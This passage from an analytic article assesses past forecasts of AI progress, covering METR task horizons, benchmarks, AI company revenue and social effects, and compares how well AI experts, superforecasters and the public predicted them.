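The objection weakens the evidence about how much AI improved. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If companies test ten models of that ability, and their results are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will solve five or more. But the objection doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best published score, and anyone predicting the best of many attempts on a short test should allow for a lucky one.

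The panel was too cautious again in April and May 2026, when it forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for December of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

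The time horizon has to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is roughly the pace it had kept since 2019. If it doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo adopted that spring, it would reach about 6.4 hours. METR added a much stronger model to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed, and Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April. He had forecast six hours for the end of the year and thinks that forecast is on track.

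The panel's other forecasts for the end of 2026 can't get a final grade until the year is over. The same goes for AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and has no results yet. Todd's verdict that nearly everyone underestimated AI is therefore provisional, and it is biased towards fast progress because only forecasts that were too low can be proved wrong before the deadline. He also has a stake in the answer because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

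*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same limitation. By August its writer had provisionally checked ten predictions for the year, with help from two AI models. One prediction, held with 80% confidence, was that AI without special preparation would not play *Pokémon* or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The writer thinks this prediction has already failed, because an AI model finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours in June.

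### Which way the errors ran

Forecasts of benchmark results since 2021 were mostly too low. The main exception is AI Digest's survey, whose participants expected more from AI than almost anyone else did. Their forecasts were still too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and were clearly too high only on SWE-bench Verified, a test with faulty problems. The 2016 survey got the total about right but had errors in both directions. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

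Revenue forecasts were further off, and again too low. AI Digest's participants forecast roughly half the actual figure for 2025. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey, found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

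Some forecasts of AI's social effects were too high and others too low. AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. But AI competes with inflation, immigration and other worries in that poll, so concern about it can grow a good deal before it shows up there. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

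Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predicted real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less data worth extrapolating from. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. Employment and output fit his description, but revenue from AI has been far higher than even the optimists expected.

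### Forecasting skill or knowledge of AI

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave the benchmark results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. On the LEAP panel, the two groups usually give similar forecasts, but when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. Since AI has mostly advanced faster than either group expected, knowledge of the field seems to have helped a little.

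AI experts don't have a consistent advantage over superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses. The researchers who expected a famous mathematical problem to be solved in 2054 knew a great deal about AI, but their field rewards them for building systems, and few have practiced predicting when those systems will be able to do particular things.

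The participants in AI Digest's survey came closest on benchmarks, and some of the best had experience with both AI and forecasting. Cotra studies AI forecasting, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, regularly does well in forecasting contests. Three members of the AI Futures Project who gave their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The survey had so few questions that much of that ranking is luck. It also can't be compared directly with the 2022 tournament, because the survey's participants forecast one year ahead instead of three, and many had just seen what o3 could do.

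Some general ability clearly matters. The educated members of the public whom the institute tested on the 2022 questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median of many participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a reader in 2022 would have gained much more from doing that than from choosing the right group. But a median can't correct a mistake that most forecasters share, and in 2022 most of them expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.
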